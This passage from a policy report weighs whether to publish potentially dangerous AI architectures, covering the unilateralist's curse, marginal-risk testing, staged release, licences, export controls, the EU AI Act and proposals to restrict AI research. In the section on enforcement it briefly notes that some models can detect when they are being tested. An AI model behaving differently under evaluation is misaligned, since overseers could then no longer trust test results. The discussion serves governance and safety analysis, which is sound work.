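The rates are illustrative, and Commey lists the real rates among the quantities nobody has measured. The model is useful mainly because it shows that withholding a design can delay the wrong people.

After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. This is good evidence that access to weights can matter in an emergency, though it is only one incident and nobody tested how other models would have done. A published architecture would not have helped, because the staff needed a working model that day.

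### Two kinds of design compared

The same analysis gives different results for different designs. The table compares a more efficient attention method with a design for agents that improve their own code. The entries are judgements based on general descriptions, so a real design could differ.

| | Efficient attention | Agents that improve their own code |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers would know anyway | Probably a similar method, since several developers work on the problem | Probably the general idea, but perhaps not a version that works |
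| Who could use it | Groups that can train or adapt a large model | Possibly anyone with a capable model and programming skills |
| What defenders could do | Use the same savings, though there is no particular flaw to fix | Isolate and monitor the agents, if every user cooperates |
| Main worry | Faster progress and cheaper use of AI for any purpose | Misuse, accidents and faster AI research |

Publishing efficient attention designs seems unlikely to favour attackers much, because lower costs help everyone who uses long texts, whether to check software for flaws or to attack it. The savings can still be large enough to matter. The AI Security Institute estimated that, at advertised prices, a long exercise in attacking a simulated network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Architecture may explain some of that difference, but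 so may model size, hardware and pricing policy.

A working design for self-improving agents is more worrying because it might need no new training. Someone could combine it with an existing open-weight model, so the shortage of computing power would offer less protection. Careless users are a problem as well as malicious ones. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the Morris worm, which a student meant to be harmless but which spread much more aggressively than he expected. Scher notes that AI systems able to do research would be easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers.

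Publishing a design poses these risks only if the design works. If it only prompts a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly, the results may be no better than the model already achieves, and publication adds almost no risk. An author should therefore measure how much the agents improve, in an isolated environment, before deciding how much detail to release.

### The unilateralist's curse

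Even if every group that holds a dangerous design means well, the one most optimistic about its effects may publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several actors can take an action that affects everyone, and each decides independently whether the action would be good.

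In their model, each group's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value $V$ plus a random error, and the group publishes if the estimate is above zero. When $V$ is negative, the chance $p$ that one group publishes by mistake, and the chance $P$ that at least one of $N$ groups does, are:

$$p = 1 - F(-V), \qquad P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

Here $F(x)$ is the probability that the error is below $x$. Suppose 20 groups hold a design that should stay private, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly publishing it. The chance that it gets out is:

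$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Suppose 20 groups independently decide whether to publish a design that should be withheld, and each has a 95% chance of deciding correctly. The chance that at least one publishes it is 64%. If one group decides never to publish, that chance falls only to 62%. This supports Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose a rule for the whole field.

The calculation assumes independent errors, but real groups read the same papers and often consult the same people. If all 20 groups always reached the same judgement, the chance of at least one publishing by mistake would be 5%. If they formed four camps of five, each following one adviser, it would be $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. In each case, an average of one group publishes by mistake, but correlated mistakes happen together, and the first release does most of the damage.

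Correlation between groups' judgements doesn't help when it comes from a shared bias. If competition for credit raised every group's chance of wrongly publishing to 30%, the risk would be at least 30% even if they all judged alike. Groups may also influence each other in ways the formula leaves out. For instance, a rumour that one group is about to publish could make the others hurry.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that groups in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their reasoning, although doing so may spread information about a dangerous design. They can also require stronger evidence of benefit as the number of groups grows. In one version of the model, where the true value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a group should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds 0.54 with two groups, or 1 with four. The groups can also vote,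 or imagine how a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until their conference at Asilomar the following February.

The main objection is that, historically, dissidents and mavericks have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues would presumably have voted against the leak. They concede it is unclear whether their principle would have improved past decisions. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this as a concession that history is against them. That is an overstatement, since Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures.

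The case for requiring wide agreement before publishing an AI design depends largely on how bad the worst outcome could be. Unilateral publication may have been good on average when mistakes were small or reversible, but that record is weak evidence about a design that could cause a catastrophe. For an ordinary efficiency improvement, requiring wide agreement would mostly delay useful work.

### Measuring marginal risk

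Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to test claims about harm in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Their test of marginal risk has six steps, which an author could adapt to a design:

1. Specify the threat, including who would use the design and for what.
2. Establish how much of that harm already happens without it.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what the release would add.
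5. Estimate how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

For example, a claim that an attention method that uses less compute will increase phishing fails at the fourth step if phishers can already write convincing emails at almost no cost. Basdevant and colleagues note that Kapoor's team applied the test to earlier work on the risks of open models and often found the evidence lacking. A risk that lacks evidence is unproven, but not necessarily small.

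The marginal-risk test conflicts with the advice of Shevlane and Dafoe, who want authors to disregard the argument that a paper adds only a little to existing literature, because every author can make that argument. If each of ten releases makes attackers 5% more capable than the one before, each change is small, but together they make attackers 63% more capable. A single author can reasonably ask about the marginal effect of one paper, but an archive or a funder that sets a policy for thousands of papers should consider the total.

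Tse and colleagues left loss of control (AI systems acting beyond human control) out of their 2026 framework because they found no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights increases this risk more than a closed release would. This finding weakens one argument against open models, but it does not address the concern that releasing models accelerates AI progress, because the closed release used for comparison would also be progress.

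Commey identifies other gaps in the evidence, including how many attackers would need a public release to act and how quickly defenders turn access into working protection. Without those figures, it is too early to claim confidently that open release is safe or dangerous.

### Hazards of untested blueprints

A design that doesn't work creates little direct danger. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, and an attacker who tries to build a system from a faulty design mostly wastes time. The document may still contain a good idea, but if it reports no results, readers have no reason to pick that idea out of thousands of others.

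A paper that presents speculation as fact can also do harm by leading a reader to spend months or savings on its design. A more serious mistake would be to rely on a safety feature that exists only in name. The *AGI Unified Theory Blueprint*, for example, lists a module for ethical reasoning and marks it as ready to implement. If a developer added software with that label to a capable agent and then monitored the agent less closely, the blueprint would have increased the risk even though its theory of intelligence was wrong.

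Reviewing blueprints also takes time that people could spend checking stronger work. The LessWrong moderators who rejected a post about the blueprint said they could not examine every theory they received. Bostrom describes a related effect, in which able researchers fear for their reputations and avoid subjects that attract crackpots. If that happened with new architectures for general intelligence, experts might overlook a sound and dangerous proposal until someone built it.

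An author deciding whether to publish an untested blueprint first needs a better estimate of whether the design works, because the author's own confidence is poor evidence. Publishing a working design could be dangerous and impossible to undo, while withholding a flawed one would do little harm. This seems to favour withholding, but the same reasoning would apply to any grand claim, however weak.

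Established researchers have help with such decisions. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a research team reports telling several Canadian government bodies about its findings on AI-driven malware before publication. Those conversations influenced how the team contained its experiments, what it published and who could access the rest. Van Derven reports getting no reply to his emails about the blueprint, but unlike the worm researchers, he had no experimental results to discuss.

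Institutional support doesn't guarantee careful publication. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. In 31 of them, the authors acknowledged possible misuse, but only seven of those 31 papers included specific countermeasures, such as restricted access or detailed advice for defenders. Preprints did worse than the other papers on only one measure, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The sample is too small to rule out a real difference, but it provides no evidence that preprint authors are unusually reckless.

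Even without expert contacts, an independent author can better decide whether to publish by running a small, isolated test of the design's central component. The test will often show that the component doesn't work as claimed, which leaves little to withhold. If it succeeds, the author has a concrete result to show a researcher in private. Finding no improvement in a small model doesn't prove that a large one would be harmless, but it is better evidence than the author's expectations.

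The author can also publish some parts and withhold others. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure that separate openness about evidence from openness about capability. At one level, authors publish their material but remove details that would help someone build or attack a system. For a blueprint, that could mean describing the test and its result but leaving out the method that produced the result.

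An author whose main worry is losing credit could deposit the design on Zenodo with restricted files, which would register a date while keeping the design private. The public title and description should not explain how the design works. A restricted file is unlikely to count as prior art, but the author could open it later if the safety concerns proved unfounded.

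## Norms, licences and laws that govern release

These precautions are voluntary for independent authors. US and EU law impose no general duty to test a design or consult anyone before describing it online, and Zenodo doesn't ask for either. AI researchers have developed voluntary practices for risky work, but mostly for companies that own trained models and conferences that review papers.

### Staged release and structured access

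OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2. In February 2019 it published a paper on the model, along with the weights of the smallest of four versions. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. The intervals gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to look for misuse, and OpenAI could have stopped releasing larger versions if they had found any.

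Researchers disagreed about the plan from the start. Some supported it, while Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype, according to Whittlestone and Ovadya. In November OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. That may be because the model was too weak to interest criminals, because the delay helped people prepare, or because misuse went unnoticed. The case therefore shows that a company can carry out a staged release, but not that doing so prevents harm.

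OpenAI used staged release only for the weights, because its paper had already described the design. An author with no weights would have to release the description in stages instead, for example by publishing test results first and the equations later.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists structured access, which keeps a system under its owner's control, as one way to stop dangerous AI from spreading. Anthropic uses structured access for Mythos Preview, which it offers to selected organisations for defensive security work. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Chinese developers were becoming more cautious too. Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4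 model before release. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, but only after a security review in which it warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems.

The author of a blueprint has no model to restrict, and can only limit the document to a few named readers.

### Review at companies and conferences

Some companies review research for possible abuse before they publish it. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote a 2019 statement in which Google said it considers the scale of the benefits and harms, how unusual the work is, and what could reduce the risk. The two researchers want established institutions to govern these decisions, so that laboratories can't cite possible misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

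Conferences can review papers from many institutions. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to submit a statement on the possible impact of their work. It also asked ethics advisers to examine some papers and rejected four on ethical grounds, according to Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A year later the conference replaced the statement with questions in a checklist. This kind of review does little to contain dangerous information, because many authors post a preprint before the conference decides, and a rejection does not take the preprint offline.

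In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, published six recommendations. It asked researchers to discuss in their papers how the work might cause harm. It asked research leaders to consider risks earlier in a project and to commend staff who identified them. It also asked conferences and journals to discuss potential harms in peer review and to set up a separate process for risky papers. The recommendations are voluntary. NeurIPS had begun its ethics reviews the year before, so it is hard to tell how much the recommendations changed.

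The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligent AI, went much further. In 2018 it announced that its researchers would keep new results private unless they explicitly decided to publish, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. By the end of 2020 its leaders had concluded that the research programme behind the policy had largely failed. Because the results stayed private, outsiders can't judge whether the policy prevented any harm, or whether outside criticism would have revealed the programme's problems sooner.

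Nuclear physics offers better evidence for voluntary secrecy. Mark and Scher (2025) recount in *Governing AI R&D* how Leo Szilard and other physicists withheld several papers in 1940 because they feared a German atomic bomb. One paper reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. A history of classification quoted by Mark and Scher suggests that the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American result. But Szilard's colleagues knew their measurement was important, while someone with an untested AI architecture doesn't know whether it contains anything to protect.

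### What researchers thought in 2019

Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at either of two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

Of those asked, 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought the same about a trained model. Support for sharing results and detailed descriptions was also strong. Respondents tended to think the field should encourage, but not require, sharing code and training data. Each person rated only three of seven parts of a research project, so each percentage is based on roughly 225 answers.

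Of the respondents, 59% also agreed that research institutions should review work before publication, though only 20% agreed strongly. Support for review is compatible with support for openness, because the survey defined review as a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, which may well end in publication. People who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support review. The survey found no significant difference between academia and industry in views on sharing.

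Under these norms, researchers should publish their architectures, but releasing the weights is optional. The survey responses were collected before GPT-3 and before several leading companies stopped describing their main models, so opinions may have changed. The survey also covered only people who had published at one of the two conferences, which excludes most independent authors.

### Which practices reach an author on Zenodo

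Most of these practices depend on an employer or a conference. Zenodo's moderators look for spam and material outside the archive's scope, so they do not replace either.

| Practice | Who carries it out | What it offers an unaffiliated author on Zenodo |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer | The author can publish results before details |
| Structured access | A developer with a running system | Little, though the author can restrict who opens the file |
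| Company review | Managers and colleagues | Nothing, unless the author recruits reviewers |
| Conference ethics review | The conference | A review, but only if the author submits the paper |
| Partnership on AI's recommendations | Researchers, research leaders, conferences and journals | Advice on discussing harm, which nobody enforces |
| Non-disclosure by default | A research group | The author can adopt it, but gives up early credit |

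### Steps an independent author can take

An author without an institution can still carry out the main parts of a review. The first step is to state a claim that a test could disprove, such as "With this memory layer, a model of 20 million weights recalls a name from 10,000 tokens earlier more often than a transformer of the same size." "This design improves reasoning" is too vague. The author should also write down in advance which result would be worrying, such as agents that keep getting better at attacking a test network after each round of changes to their own code.

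The next step is a small test in an isolated environment, repeated with different random starting weights. Suppose three runs of the new design end with losses of 3.09, 3.13 and 3.14, and three runs of the standard design end with 3.10, 3.12 and 3.15. The averages, 3.120 and 3.123, differ by 0.003, while runs of the same design differ by up to 0.05. The author has no evidence of an improvement, although someone who ran each design once might have reported one.

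If the test shows a dangerous ability, the author needs confidential advice from people with no stake in the design. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a committee for each decision to withhold information, made up of at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the subject. An author working alone could seek the same mix by consulting one person who has built similar systems and another who studies misuse.

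Finding them is hard. Van Derven writes that agencies and researchers ignored all his emails about the *AGI Unified Theory Blueprint*. But on the same page he shows the headers of a reply that he attributes to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which apparently said only "Thank You". The finished blueprint has 424 pages. A busy expert is more likely to answer a one-page message that contains one claim, one measurement and one question. The author should leave out the sensitive details until someone has agreed to read them in confidence, and should allow a month or two for a reply.

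Whittlestone and Ovadya divide a release into its content, its timing and its audience. The author can change each of them separately, depending on what the test and the reviewers found:

| Finding | A reasonable release |
|---|---|
| No improvement | Publish the design, the code and the negative result |
| An ordinary gain in efficiency | Publish the equations, code and comparison |
| A plausible route to serious misuse | Publish the result without the method, or show the method only to selected researchers |
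| Reviewers disagree about a serious danger | Hold the design and set a date to reconsider |
| No test was possible | Describe the design as a proposal, and leave out claims about what it can do |

These are judgements, and if a reviewer gives a specific reason to think the design is dangerous, the author should weigh that reason more heavily than their own optimism.

An author who withholds something should record why. Under the committee proposal, the reviewers would sign a public log entry and the publication would name them, while the sensitive content stayed private. This makes it harder to use safety as an excuse for selective secrecy. But a public notice can draw attention to the method, so if the danger is serious, a private record held by the reviewers may be safer.

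### Why a licence gives little control over a design

Authors sometimes try to prevent misuse through a licence. Van Derven released the February 2026 edition of *A 119-Module Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Blueprint* under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. It lets people copy and adapt the document if they credit him, don't use it commercially and release their adaptations under the same licence. He added that people may use the work only for research, academic discussion and controlled simulation, and that any derivative work must keep the safety mechanisms.

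These licence terms have little effect on someone who wants to build the system, because copyright protects the text, drawings and code, but not the method they describe. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system" or "method of operation" from protection. EU law on computer programs also excludes the underlying ideas and principles.

A company could read the blueprint and write its own program with a visual memory and a contradiction checker. If it copied none of Van Derven's text or code, it wouldn't need his permission, so the licence's conditions wouldn't bind it. It could sell the program without any of the safety modules. The licence would apply if the company sold copies of the PDF or pasted the sample code into its product.

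Van Derven's disclosure page adds terms he calls a "RAIL-style" licence. RAIL licences ("Responsible AI Licenses") let people use a model or program but prohibit certain applications. His version forbids use in weapons or oppressive surveillance, and military use without civilian oversight. He describes a violation as a breach of an "ethical contract", but an ordinary contract requires both parties to agree, and someone who downloads a public PDF has probably not agreed to anything.

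The terms also conflict with each other and with how he distributed the work. The Creative Commons licence permits any non-commercial use of the text, but his own conditions permit only some. His disclosure page describes the blueprint as available only through controlled links, but the Zenodo record is public. It also gives an address on IPFS, a network that stores files on many people's computers, and includes an invitation to "Pin and Share" the document. Van Derven can't delete the copies that readers keep by doing so.

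Licences are more useful for code and weights than for methods, because people usually have to copy code or weights to use them. To enforce a licence, the owner still has to discover the violation and be able to afford a lawsuit, and a criminal or a foreign military is unlikely to care. A patent does cover a method, but an applicant has to describe the invention publicly to get one.

### US export controls

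The US restricts exports of some technology and software, and sending information abroad can count as an export. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, however, the Export Administration Regulations do not cover unclassified technology or software once it is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. The rule counts posting on public internet sites as publication, so a public architecture paper on Zenodo qualifies. The text, current in August 2026, has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use to make firearms, but none for AI designs.

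The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers the rules, also exempts fundamental research, university courses and published patent applications in its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Other agencies have separate controls, for example on military and nuclear technology.

If only selected readers can open a restricted file, it isn't published in this sense, and the exemption may not apply. The rule does cover manuscripts that an author sends to journal reviewers, or to researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention that the work will become public if accepted for publication. An author who shares a design abroad while planning to keep it secret can't rely on that provision. They may still not need a licence, because BIS requires one only for certain items, destinations and uses. But an American author who follows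 the advice to consult privately should check whether they need one before sending a sensitive design to someone in another country.

Van Derven declared his own "export restriction" forbidding embargoed nations from using the architecture, but a private declaration doesn't create an export control. An author who also restricted who could pass the document on might even weaken the claim that it was published.

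BIS came closer to regulating AI models directly in January 2025, when its AI Diffusion Rule added what BIS described as a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and exempted open-weight models, along with closed models weaker than the best open ones. Because the new control was on weights, it would not have stopped anyone from publishing an architecture.

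The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025). But the department did not complete the formal procedure for rescinding it. After a ruling by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, another law firm, Pillsbury, warned exporters that the rule was still technically in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case.

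The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order a patent applicant not to disclose an invention that affects national security. The government has issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography over the decades, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The orders apply to patent applications, so an author who uploads a design without seeking a patent does not go through this security review.

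### Free speech and the publication of algorithms

The exemption for published work reflects a wider problem for any US government that wants to stop people from describing an algorithm. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a munition, so Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court agreed that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, applied to his source code. An appeals court later distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and neither decision binds other courts today.

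Mark and Scher infer that courts would probably protect the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers read and discuss them, but not the weights, which nobody reads as an argument or explanation. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. On either view, a written description of an architecture has a stronger claim to protection than a trained model.

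A prior restraint is an order that stops publication in advance, and US courts presume that it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers and lost. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

In 1979, the US government won a federal court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order.

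A blueprint with no test results would be very unlikely to meet that standard. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction caused by AI. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave the government a better example of harm, but that harm did not come from a published design. Scher works for MIRI, which favours restrictions on AI research, so his view that such restrictions face a serious constitutional obstacle is more persuasive than the same view from someone who opposes them.

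A licensing system can survive a free-speech challenge if it has clear standards and quick decisions, allows appeals to a court, and requires the government to justify a refusal. Mark and Scher expect that courts would accept such a system for the release of dangerous models more readily than a system for classifying research.

### The EU AI Act's relief for open models

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and models that companies supply in the EU. It doesn't restrict the publication of a paper that describes an architecture, because the paper is neither a system nor a model. The Act also gives some developers a reason to publish such a paper.

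Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The first two requirements don't apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. To qualify for this exemption, the developer must also publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and how to use it.

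The relief doesn't cover the copyright policy or the data summary, which remain compulsory. Models with "systemic risk" get no relief. The Act presumes such a risk above $10^{25}$ training operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a third of the threshold, so an open-weight model trained with that much compute could qualify for the relief if its licence did. A developer who added Van Derven's restrictions to a trained model would probably lose the relief, because a licence that bans commercial use doesn't allow free use and distribution.

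Under a separate provision, Article 2(12), the Act does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, use prohibited practices or fall under the transparency rules for systems such as chatbots. Writing a blueprint doesn't require either provision, but anyone who builds a product from it has to check the rules for that product, whatever disclaimers the blueprint contains.

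### China's draft export rules

China may do more than the US or the EU to restrict open release. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed banning the export of 14 more technologies and requiring a licence to export another 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Companies had to start registering exports of all 40 immediately, before the rules were final, which no earlier revision of China's export control list had required.

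Of the 40 technologies covered by China's proposed export controls, 23 concern AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds that include $10^{26}$ training operations, two trillion weights and a world top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. If the size threshold applies on its own, it would cover Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The ministry has described the controls as limited in scope and would still allow foreign customers to use certain AI services online. The proposal was open for comment until 15 November.

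The draft's effect on published architectures is unclear. It covers "core technologies" behind some models, which could include unpublished designs. The registration rule applies when a company sells or licenses technology abroad or comes under foreign control. Posting a paper isn't a listed case, but the ministry can add others. Chinese companies have published many of the most detailed descriptions of large models, including DeepSeek's attention method, so other developers could learn less if those companies' lawyers interpret the rules cautiously.

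### Proposals to restrict AI research

Some researchers want governments to control the publication of powerful AI methods. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest that governments and developers may need to restrict "high-risk algorithmic secrets", meaning insights that make powerful models cheaper to train or give them new abilities. Scher describes a system that would require high-risk organisations and researchers to submit their results to an authority before publishing.

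The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI's governance team published in November 2025. The US and China would sign it first, and other countries could join later. Article VIII would restrict research that significantly increases the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduces the computing power needed to build it. An international body would classify such research as prohibited or controlled, and officials would monitor and review controlled research. Countries would have to prevent prohibited research and could not help anyone share it, whether by publishing, teaching, funding or hosting.

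Specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The restrictions would extend beyond neural networks, because the drafters worry that another approach could also lead to superintelligence. A symbolic architecture from an independent author could therefore be restricted, but only if it would materially advance AI towards superintelligence.

The draft also limits training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the main thresholds, which make it possible to compare the proposal with existing models:

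| Training computation | Rule in the draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above $10^{22}$ operations | Monitoring and approval | The largest RWKV model of 2023, at $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Above $10^{24}$ operations | Prohibited | DeepSeek-V3, at about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |

MIRI wants the research restrictions to protect these limits. If a new method cut the computation needed for a dangerous model by a factor of ten, a developer might be able to build one while staying below the threshold.

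Article IX of the draft treaty would help independent authors. It requires each country to set up an agency that advises researchers on the rules and provides a secure way to report accidental discoveries. An author who feared that a design was dangerous could then contact the agency instead of emailing strangers. A government could create such an agency without adopting the rest of the treaty.

These proposals have narrower support than the number of documents suggests. Scher contributed to nearly all of the documents, and they rest on the premise that superintelligence built with current methods would probably be catastrophic. Someone who doubts that premise has much less reason to accept the restrictions.

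### Objections to restricting publication

Enforcement would be difficult. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, but that tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. They expect intelligence agencies to notice large projects but concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could escape detection. Scher suggests looking for unexplained improvements in AI models as a sign of secret research. He also notes that researchers can't yet reliably predict how a given input will affect a model's abilities, and that some models can detect when they are being tested.

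In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) argues from history that controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks export controls on AI models can still work, but only at certain chokepoints.

MIRI's drafters reply that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban could slow dangerous work even if some people broke it. That is plausible for researchers at companies and universities, but less so for an anonymous author with no job in the field to lose. However, such an author is also less likely to have the computing power to develop a major advance.

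Reviewing papers before publication would also take a lot of work. If an initial check flagged only 1% of the papers that arXiv now receives, and each flagged paper needed three reviews, that archive alone would require about 1,200 reviews a month. Reviewers would have to judge which designs "dramatically" reduce computation, often before anyone had tested them at full scale. Their mistakes could block ordinary efficiency research or allow the release of an architecture as influential as the transformer.

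Besides delay, the objection from scientific freedom is that researchers who don't know where the boundary lies may avoid nearby subjects, including safety research that requires powerful methods. The draft lets them ask for clarification, but the officials could later change the boundary. Supporters cite the Asilomar conference of 1975 as evidence that scientists will accept limits on dangerous experiments, but those limits were voluntary guidelines that the scientists helped write. Punishing an author for publishing an equation would need much stronger justification.

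Critics also fear that restrictions would concentrate power. Whether they would depends on what governments restrict. A ban only on publishing advanced designs would worsen the present imbalance, because large companies could keep developing them in private while outsiders lost access to the research. MIRI's draft avoids this by also restricting private research and large training runs. But it gives the power to governments instead, since the US and China would initially control the council that can veto changes to the rules, and researchers in other countries would have to work within limits set by those two governments.
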